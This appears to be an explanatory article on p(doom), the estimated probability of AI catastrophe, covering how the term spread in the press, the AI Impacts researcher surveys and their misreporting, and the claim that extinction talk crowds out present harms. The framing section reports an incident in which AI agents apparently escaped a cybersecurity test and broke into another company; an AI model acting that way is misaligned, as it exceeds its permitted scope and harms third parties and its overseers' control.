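# P(doom) in the news: the probability of AI catastrophe as a media story, and what critics say it crowds out

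## What p(doom) means and what it might crowd out

P(doom) is a person's estimate, usually given as a percentage, of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. Estimates from well-known researchers range from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to above 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Each figure is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person believes something, because there are no past AI extinctions to count and no model that forecasters agree on. The figures have become common in AI news, and critics object that nobody can justify them and that they draw attention away from damage AI systems already do.

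The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that often discusses AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested attention-seeking as one possible reason. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had attracted notice by giving a probability of 0.5 in a book. "Doom sells," Tyler wrote. By doom he meant the end of the world in general, not AI in particular. Seventeen years later, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people made much the same accusation of marketing against the AI company Anthropic when one of its researchers gave his own estimate in public.

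For more than a decade the term circulated mainly among forum regulars and AI researchers. Then in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and senior scientists began to warn publicly about where the technology was going. In July the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions for months. *AI's dark in-joke* (ABC News, 2023), an Australian report published the same month, presented P(doom) as a question experts asked each other. In December Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained it as a score out of 100, with a high score marking someone as a "doomer". The writer gave a personal figure of "maybe 0.05", which is one chance in 2,000 on that scale but one in 20 as an ordinary probability.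 The article doesn't make clear which was meant.

### What counts as doom

The bigger ambiguity is in the word "doom". ABC News meant a hostile AI beyond human control, or one that people deploy against humanity. Eisikovits wrote of "a large-scale catastrophe". A page by campaigners against superintelligence, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, refers to "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any point in the indefinite future, and that many people also use the term for nuclear war and climate change. King advised dropping the shorthand and naming the events one means.

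At least three outcomes need separate names. Extinction means no humans are left. Disempowerment means humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, for instance because AI systems govern the world and nobody can remove them. The term existential risk covers both, since it refers to any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lesser catastrophe may kill millions of people but leave a civilisation that recovers.

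Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the definition of p(doom) matters. Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, is an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend). In April 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the probability that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die from any cause within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that period. A reporter could accurately have given either 11 or 46 per cent as his p(doom). Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

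Estimates for lesser catastrophes can look just like these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody takes additional measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and one very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), stated the threshold, but a headline with "10 per cent" and "AI catastrophe" in it probably won't. Three months later Evan Hubinger, who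 leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a similar figure for a far worse event, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, as Axios reported.

A person's p(doom) also depends on the conditions and deadline attached to it. ABC News reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, based his 20 per cent on three estimates: a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, a "greater than 50 per cent" chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity at scale, and perhaps a 50 per cent chance of holding off such attacks. If he simply multiplied, the second estimate must have been about 80 per cent, because 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. That result allows for a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within the decade. Assuming it does arrive, the same beliefs yield 40 per cent. Two people who share Bengio's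 beliefs could therefore report 20 and 40 per cent if only one of them assumes that human-level AI will be built.

Axios suggests that people inside an AI laboratory may say 10 per cent to mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Most people outside hear a safety alarm, the sort of number that would ground an aircraft. They can reasonably be alarmed if a researcher sincerely believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, even if the number is a loose estimate.

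### Safety, ethics and harms already under way

Much of the argument about p(doom) is between two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that people might not be able to control a system much more capable than themselves. Engineers later turned this worry into research problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the reward it trains on, or how to supervise work too complex for a person to check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, shaped the field's priorities. AI ethics has roots in critical theory and the social study of technology. Its researchers mainly study systems already in use, and ask whether they are fair, who answers for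 their mistakes, and whether the people they affect can find out how they work.

Safety researchers and ethics researchers can diagnose the same failure differently. Suppose hiring software keeps rejecting older applicants. A safety researcher tends to say that its designers specified the objective badly. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past hiring decisions went into the data, and who decided that a machine should sort applicants at all.

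Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely work together. In a sample of 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. The fields are less separate than that sounds, since the study sorted papers by keyword and about half of the authors in its network had published work that matched both keyword lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate how 3,555 papers dealt with the other field. It placed 95.4 per cent under "disengagement" and only 32 papers under "radical confrontation". "Disengagement" is a strong word for some of these, because a paper on loan scoring need not discuss superintelligence. Still, the open hostility seen in the press and on social media seems to be rare in journals and conference proceedings.

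Even the word "safety" is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving it for future catastrophes, partly because governments would then leave experts on present harms out of deliberations about "AI safety", and developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

Those present harms have a long record. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, recalls automated errors that deprived people of state benefits, and mistranslated testimony that deprived refugees of asylum. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a job-seeker over 40, pursue an age-discrimination claim against the software company Workday on behalf of other older applicants. Mobley says Workday's screening tools helped employers turn him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. In August 2025 Anthropic reported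 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and extort them. In January 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the platform X after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children.

The extortion case is hard to classify as only a present harm or only a doom story. It is a crime with victims, so it is a present harm, but a safety researcher will also see an early version of the automated cyberattacks in catastrophe scenarios. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes people weaponising AI as one of the two broad routes to disaster, along with people losing control of it. Anyone counting "doom stories" against "present-harm stories" has to decide how to classify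 such cases, and the decision could easily change the result.

### One break-in, two stories

Researchers who study the news call the selection and emphasis in a story its frame. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, wrote in 1993 that framing means defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. Journalists can do all of that without getting a fact wrong. They could do so, for example, in reporting on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

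A reporter could tell this as a step towards extinction. AI agents escaped a test meant to contain them and attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. Today's agents are much weaker than those that laboratories plan to build, and if a superintelligent system did the same thing, people might never regain control of it. In this version, the cause is the technology itself or the race to build it, and the fitting remedies are more alignment research, a pause, or a treaty banning superintelligence. OpenAI's staff appear mostly as experts who can explain how dangerous such behaviour might become.

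Another reporter could treat it as a case of negligence. OpenAI was testing software for its ability to break into computers, didn't seal off the test properly, and let another company bear the consequences. In this version, the cause is a firm whose managers approved the setup, and the remedy is damages, an outside audit of test environments, and perhaps a fine. The story need not mention extinction, and it would treat the agents much like a chemical that leaked from a tank, as a hazard the company failed to contain.

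The choice also affects what each reporter does next. One rings an alignment researcher and asks for a p(doom), while the other asks who signed off on the network configuration. Reporting a bare probability tends to produce the first kind of story, because no company appears in "a 10 per cent chance of extinction". But an extinction story can also blame firms directly. Axios quoted Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, as accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

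Framing concerns how a story is told, while agenda-setting concerns which stories people get and how often. The more coverage an issue receives, the more important audiences tend to think it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the classic test of this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. But editors also cover what audiences already care about, so the match couldn't show whether coverage was shaping opinion or following it. Later researchers therefore altered television newscasts and showed different versions to different viewers. People who saw more about a problem came away rating it as more important. These findings don't imply that when one problem gains importance in people's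 minds, another must lose as much.

### Where to look for crowding out

Critics of doom talk need that further step. Eisikovits took it in 2023 when he wrote that fears of an AI cataclysm "obscure" subtler harms, such as people losing the habit of making their own judgements. Roytburg and Miller call the general claim the distraction argument. "Attention" can mean several things in this argument, and people often use evidence about one of them to settle claims about another.

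Crowding out could mean taking up news space. To test that, someone would have to sort a large sample of AI stories by topic and track the counts through a surge of extinction coverage. Shares alone would mislead, because a topic's share can fall while its coverage grows. If outlets ran 100 AI stories a month, 40 of them about present harms, and after a surge ran 300, with 60 about present harms, the share about present harms would fall from 40 to 20 per cent even though the number rose by half. The critic would have to show that there would have been more than 60 without the talk of doom. That could well be true, since reporters have limited time, but showing it would require a comparison, for instance with outlets that largely ignored the surge.

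Public concern about present harms may also be crowded out. Polls taken at a single moment are little help in testing this, because they can't show whether people who fear extinction worry less about fraud or simply worry more about everything. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to read about extinction, present harms or an unrelated topic, then ask all of them how much each danger concerns them. If crowding out occurs, people who read about extinction should be less concerned about present harms than those who read about the unrelated topic. The effect could quite possibly go the other way, with one alarming story about AI making people more receptive to the next.

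According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), people in AI ethics complain that funding, students and government attention flow towards existential risk, while people on the other side sometimes dispute that the imbalance exists. Budgets and statutes can settle whether it exists, but an investigator would need other evidence to show that talk of extinction caused it, such as a funder's stated reasons or the drafting history of a bill. It also matters how the money would otherwise have been spent. If a donor who pays for research on superintelligence would otherwise have bought malaria nets, AI ethics has lost no funding.

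*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. Part of its evidence is that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations still received funding. This is evidence against a collapse of interest. But searches are weak evidence about attention in newspapers or parliaments, and interest might have risen faster without the focus on existential risk. The critics haven't shown that it would have, because nobody has yet compared actual interest with what it would otherwise have been.

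## The survey of AI researchers behind the extinction headlines

Many headlines about what "AI researchers" think of extinction come from one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, ran the first in 2016 and others in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Each time, Grace's team asked people who had recently published at leading AI venues when machines would reach various milestones and what the consequences would be. Only a few questions were about extinction, but the answers to them became the surveys' most quoted results.

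### The questions and the answers

In the general version of the extinction question, the team asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the team added a third, the general version with a 100-year limit. Each respondent got one version at random. All three cover disempowerment along with extinction, so an answer of 10 per cent could be almost entirely for extinction or almost entirely for disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability respondents gave.

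The 2022 survey team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 738 people replied, or 17 per cent, which implies roughly 4,300 invitations. Only 149 people answered the general version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent, and another 162 answered the version about control, with a median of 10 per cent.

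The 2023 survey was much larger. The team added four more venues, offered most of those invited $50, and wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received replies from 2,778 researchers, or 15 per cent of the working addresses. Respondents got one of the extinction questions and a broader one that dates from 2016. For the broader question, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

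| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 per cent to the general question. The mean of 14.4 per cent also cited for 2023 is for the version of the question with a 100-year limit.

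AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 answers were at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent were at least 25 per cent. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, meaning that about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and about a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Portfolio's figures are consistent with the upper two quartiles.

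### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 12 and 60 per cent. The median is the middle answer, 5. The mean is the total divided by five, 80 ÷ 5 = 16. If the most worried researcher goes from 60 to 95, the mean rises to 23 and the median stays at 5. If instead the middle researcher goes from 5 to 10, the median doubles to 10 and the mean rises to 17.

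The second change is roughly what happened between 2023 and 2024. The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose by only about two points, so researchers became more worried, but by much less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the answers probably bunch at 5 and 10. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who got the general question had already answered 10 or more, and the median would have jumped to 10 if another three in a hundred had done the same.

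A reporter describing a typical respondent should use the median. The mean gives more weight to the minority with very high answers, which makes it useful for measuring the group's total worry but a poor description of individual respondents.

### How much depends on the wording

In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI was twice the median for a catastrophe from AI advances in general. The two medians are inconsistent, because the general category includes the specific one and so must be at least as probable. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question, but two randomly chosen groups should have given compatible answers. Perhaps a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. There may also be little to explain. In 2023, 51 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of the other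 answered 10 per cent or more, and a gap that small between groups of that size could well be chance.

The broader question produced a more troubling result. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was only 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the general extinction question. It should have been higher, because "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and probably other things, and because the question assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Respondents who have to divide 100 points among five outcomes may leave less for the worst one. Some may also think that humans could lose control for good and still live well, and so not count disempowerment as necessarily extremely bad, but that view would have to be fairly common to explain the whole gap.

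The forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. Respondents in the latest survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042, but the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation only by 2098, Portfolio reports. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be nearly the same.

Grace and colleagues cite an even larger effect from a different survey. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's. A millionfold drop would turn 5 per cent into one in 20 million.

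AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001 per cent but feels obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, even though they are the most likely to have compared it with other rare disasters. Grace also knows of only one study with this result. The point about rounding doesn't address the possibility that many people have no settled number until the format of a question suggests a scale to them.

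### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of the more than 700 leading academics and researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 of them answered the one extinction question with a median of 10 per cent, which was about failing to control AI. The general extinction question, which matches the essay's description better, had a median of 5 per cent. A broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes gives the claim some support, because 48 per cent of the 559 people who answered it gave at least 10 per cent. So "half" wasn't a wild exaggeration, but readers would have assumed that 700 people had answered one question about extinction.

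Portfolio's summary line in October 2026 made nearly the same claim, that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. This time the evidence is much better: 51 per cent of 1,489 answers. A reader of that line still can't tell that:

- "AI researchers" means authors at six publication venues, and only about a tenth of those invited replied
- the 51 per cent combines answers with a 100-year limit and answers with no limit
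- about a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less
- the answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

Portfolio explains the sample and the age of the data later in its article, and adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The age matters because the researchers answered long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower one and 34 per cent a faster one. The questions are too different to measure a change, but opinion has probably shifted.

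Coverage of the 2023 survey contained more obvious mistakes. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left disempowerment out of the headline and opened with a 5 per cent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", although the median for the question about control was 10 per cent. IFLScience called the 5 per cent median a mean, which understated the actual mean by a factor of three. VentureBeat wrote that roughly half of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but the error was in the paper itself, where Grace and colleagues use the same phrase. If 51 per cent had answered more than 10, the median would have been above 10, and it was exactly 10. The abstract's wording, "at least 10 per cent", must be right. The difference could be large because so many respondents answered 10.

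Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a deeper objection, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The surveys don't illustrate this well, because Grace's team also asked about present harms. In the latest one, 83 per cent of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. For two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals, the figures were 46 and 43 per cent. Reporters could have led with deepfakes, but Grace and colleagues put the extinction figures in their abstract, so newsrooms weren't solely responsible for the emphasis.

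Respondents who rate deepfakes as more concerning can still believe that AI might end humanity, since concern may reflect how likely something is or how bad it would be. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. That is consistent with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because a person may think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster at some unspecified date and still worry more about something else.

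### Other groups, other numbers

Opinion varies widely among people who publish on AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2 per cent to an "extremely bad" outcome. In another team's 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record at predicting events) put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent.

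Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

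Field's results could mean either that knowing the arguments makes people worry or that people who already worry go and read the arguments.

People who work on the risk give far higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people due to attend. The 59 who allowed publication of their answers gave a median probability of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments better than most NeurIPS authors. But they probably wouldn't have chosen this career if they had thought the risk was 1 per cent, so their median doesn't show what a neutral person would conclude after studying the subject.

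An audience at Harvard gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of an event on the subject asked attendees an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. The organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges to choose from, and people who attend an event about AI extinction are not a random sample.

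*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question. The paper warns against treating the results as independent judgements, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A chatbot asked whether the researchers are right may therefore repeat the researchers' own estimate.

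### Who replies, and what they know

Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer AI Impacts' emails. Grace thinks AI safety specialists probably were, but that there are too few of them to affect the results much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and payment gave unconcerned people a reason to reply too. In 2023, about 95 per cent of those who answered any questions finished the survey. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

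Grace and colleagues point out that a response rate of 15 per cent is ordinary for a survey this large, but the results could still be biased if the researchers who replied were more worried than those who didn't. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose that only 45 per cent of the researchers who didn't reply would have given that answer. The share among everyone invited would then be about 47 per cent (0.15 × 58 + 0.85 × 45), and the median estimate would fall below 5 per cent. The team's checks found no sign of a gap that large, but Grace concedes that the bias is hard to rule out.

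Surveys may also be biased in the other direction, by overrepresenting researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average, but those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk. Of the twelve people who told the team why they had declined the 2024 survey, two did so partly because they objected to such research, and one of these said that "long-term" risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve people out of thousands are too few to show how common such objections are.

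Critics also point out that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The team has also published the questions and anonymised answers, which is a better safeguard because sceptics can check both.

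The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Designing image classifiers does little to prepare someone to estimate whether governments will keep control of machines that don't exist yet. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The team's best defence against bias is that people who had hardly thought about the question gave the same median as everyone else, but if so, thinking about the question had little effect on the median. When asked about concerns over future AI risks, 55 per cent of respondents said they came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

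Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters and that their predictions are unreliable. Grace defends the survey more modestly, as evidence against the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The public could reasonably relax if that were true, but thousands of answers show that it isn't. Whether the median is 5 or 10 per cent hardly matters for this purpose.

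## How p(doom) became an interview question

Reporters like to attribute estimates to named people, which they can't do with a survey median. Since 2023, interviewers have asked executives, regulators and each other for a personal p(doom), and have often published the answers side by side without the conditions each person attached.

### From a podcast to a table of names

The word "doom" appeared in headlines before the notation "p(doom)" did. In April 2023, Paul Christiano discussed several bad outcomes on the technology podcast Bankless and thought their combined chances might be 50-50. Fortune (2023) and several other outlets reported this in early May.

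The term p(doom) followed in July. Eisikovits explained it in the opening lines of an essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, and Fortune reprinted the essay on 7 July. A week later, ABC News in Australia ran a long feature on the question.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, gave the term a much larger audience on 6 December 2023 with "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". Business Insider's explainer came out the next day, and so did Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023). Readers of the Fast Company article got a row of names to compare themselves with, from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25 per cent, to Yudkowsky at over 95. They also got an average of 40 per cent from a survey of AI engineers. (Wikipedia dates this article to 12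 July, probably because someone read 7/12 in the American order.)

The question soon spread beyond people who work on AI. When Roose asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she said about 15 per cent. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, made "What's your P(doom)?" a regular segment and the show's tagline.

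In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage at an Axios conference in Washington. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He then gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios put the figure in its headline despite his dislike of the term, and other technology sites wrote their own stories from the clip.

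Wikipedia's article on p(doom) now has a table of about forty people, with a percentage and a date for each and a photograph of most. They include Nobel laureates, a live streamer, and Roose, at 5 to 15 per cent. Giving a number helps a person get listed. In June 2025 Lex Fridman interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but was optimistic that people would deal with it. Fridman put his own figure at about 10 per cent, and the table lists him but not Pichai.

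### Why one number makes news

A p(doom) is one person's estimate, and that person often builds the technology. It is short and alarming, and an editor can set it beside other people's. These features could be enough to explain the coverage, but the research supporting that explanation is uneven, and nobody seems to have run an experiment on p(doom) headlines.

Researchers use the term "news values" for the qualities that lead editors to pick one event over another. Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge proposed twelve in 1965, after studying how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Their list includes negativity, a link to powerful people, and a lack of ambiguity. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill listed fifteen in 2017, including bad news, magnitude and "the power elite". A story about an Anthropic executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent fits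 both lists well. But both lists are based mostly on stories that newspapers printed, and researchers would also need the stories that editors rejected to show that a quality got a story into the paper.

Experiments on headlines are better evidence. Hillary Shulman, David Markowitz and Todd Rogers reported in 2024 on more than 30,000 headline tests at the Washington Post and Upworthy, a site known for viral stories. Readers tended to click on the simpler headline, though the advantage was small. This supports the idea that brevity helps, since a figure like "25%" is very simple.

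A p(doom) is easy to read but hard to interpret. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on about 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. Many people elsewhere thought it would rain for 30 per cent of the time or over 30 per cent of the area. Weather forecasters have records of millions of days and predict a fairly clear event, yet the public still misinterprets the number. A p(doom) seems unambiguous enough to meet Galtung and Ruge's condition for news, but only to a reader who doesn't ask what it measures.

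A named person probably helps too, but isn't necessary, since AI Impacts' surveys made headlines around the world with medians from anonymous researchers. It may matter more that the numbers go into a ranking. Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn gave American voters a CD of news reports during the 2000 presidential campaign and recorded which ones they opened. Reports on who was winning were the most popular. A table of p(doom)s has some of the same appeal, since readers can see at once who is at the top. The comparison is imperfect, because election polls, unlike p(doom)s, all measure the same thing.

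The evidence that alarm attracts readers is mixed. In a 2023 study, Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 versions of Upworthy headlines, which had produced 5.7 million clicks from 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent in relative terms. About 1.5 per cent of views led to a click, so the extra word brought in roughly 35 more clicks for every 100,000 views. Words associated with sadness raised the rate, but words associated with fear slightly lowered it.

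That last result counts against the idea that fear reliably sells. But Upworthy specialised in uplifting stories, and the tests compared different headlines for the same story, so they don't show whether a story about extinction draws more readers than one about biased hiring software. Stuart Soroka and colleagues measured how the bodies of more than 1,100 people in 17 countries reacted to television news. Reactions to negative stories were stronger on average, but individuals differed widely. Editors do seem to believe that fear attracts readers. David Rozado and colleagues used a language model to label 23 million headlines from 47 outlets popular in the United States, and found that the share expressing fear rose by 150 per cent between 2000 and 2019.

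Finally, warnings about AI may be more persuasive when they come from insiders. In 1993 Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell pooled experiments on persuasion and found that differences between speakers explained about 9 per cent of the variation in results, with expertise mattering most. That figure is probably too high, because it comes only from studies with significant results. A warning may also be more convincing when it appears to hurt the speaker's interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. An AI executive who says that AI might kill everyone seems to be in a similar position, although critics dispute that such warnings hurt the companies.

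Being an insider may well be the most important of these qualities. A member of the public who says there's a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe doesn't get an Axios headline, however short and frightening the number is.

### How the conditions get lost

Within about a week, reporters took two different headline figures from Christiano's podcast appearance. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (Cuthbertson, 2023) used 50 per cent. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) used the same figure, although the article opened with a quotation about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, by Al-Sibai, used the top of that range. In December, Business Insider's explainer of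 p(doom) quoted the 10 to 20 per cent and left out the 50.

The Independent also overstated Christiano's role by calling him a "ChatGPT creator". He had worked on a training method that ChatGPT depends on, but he left OpenAI the year before ChatGPT's release.

Christiano had tried to prevent the confusion. On 27 April, several days before the headlines about 50 per cent, he published his breakdown because he had seen people misinterpret numbers he gave on a podcast. The 50 per cent roughly matches his 46 per cent for an irreversibly damaged future. He reached 46 by adding three parts:

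- 22 points for AI takeover
- 9 points for most humans dying without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war
- 15 points for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy".

He thought most humans would die in only half of the takeover cases. Adding those 11 points to the 9 gives a 20 per cent chance that most humans die, the figure closest to extinction. In the other 26 of the 46 points that newspapers reported as "doom", most people survive, though the outcome is still very bad.

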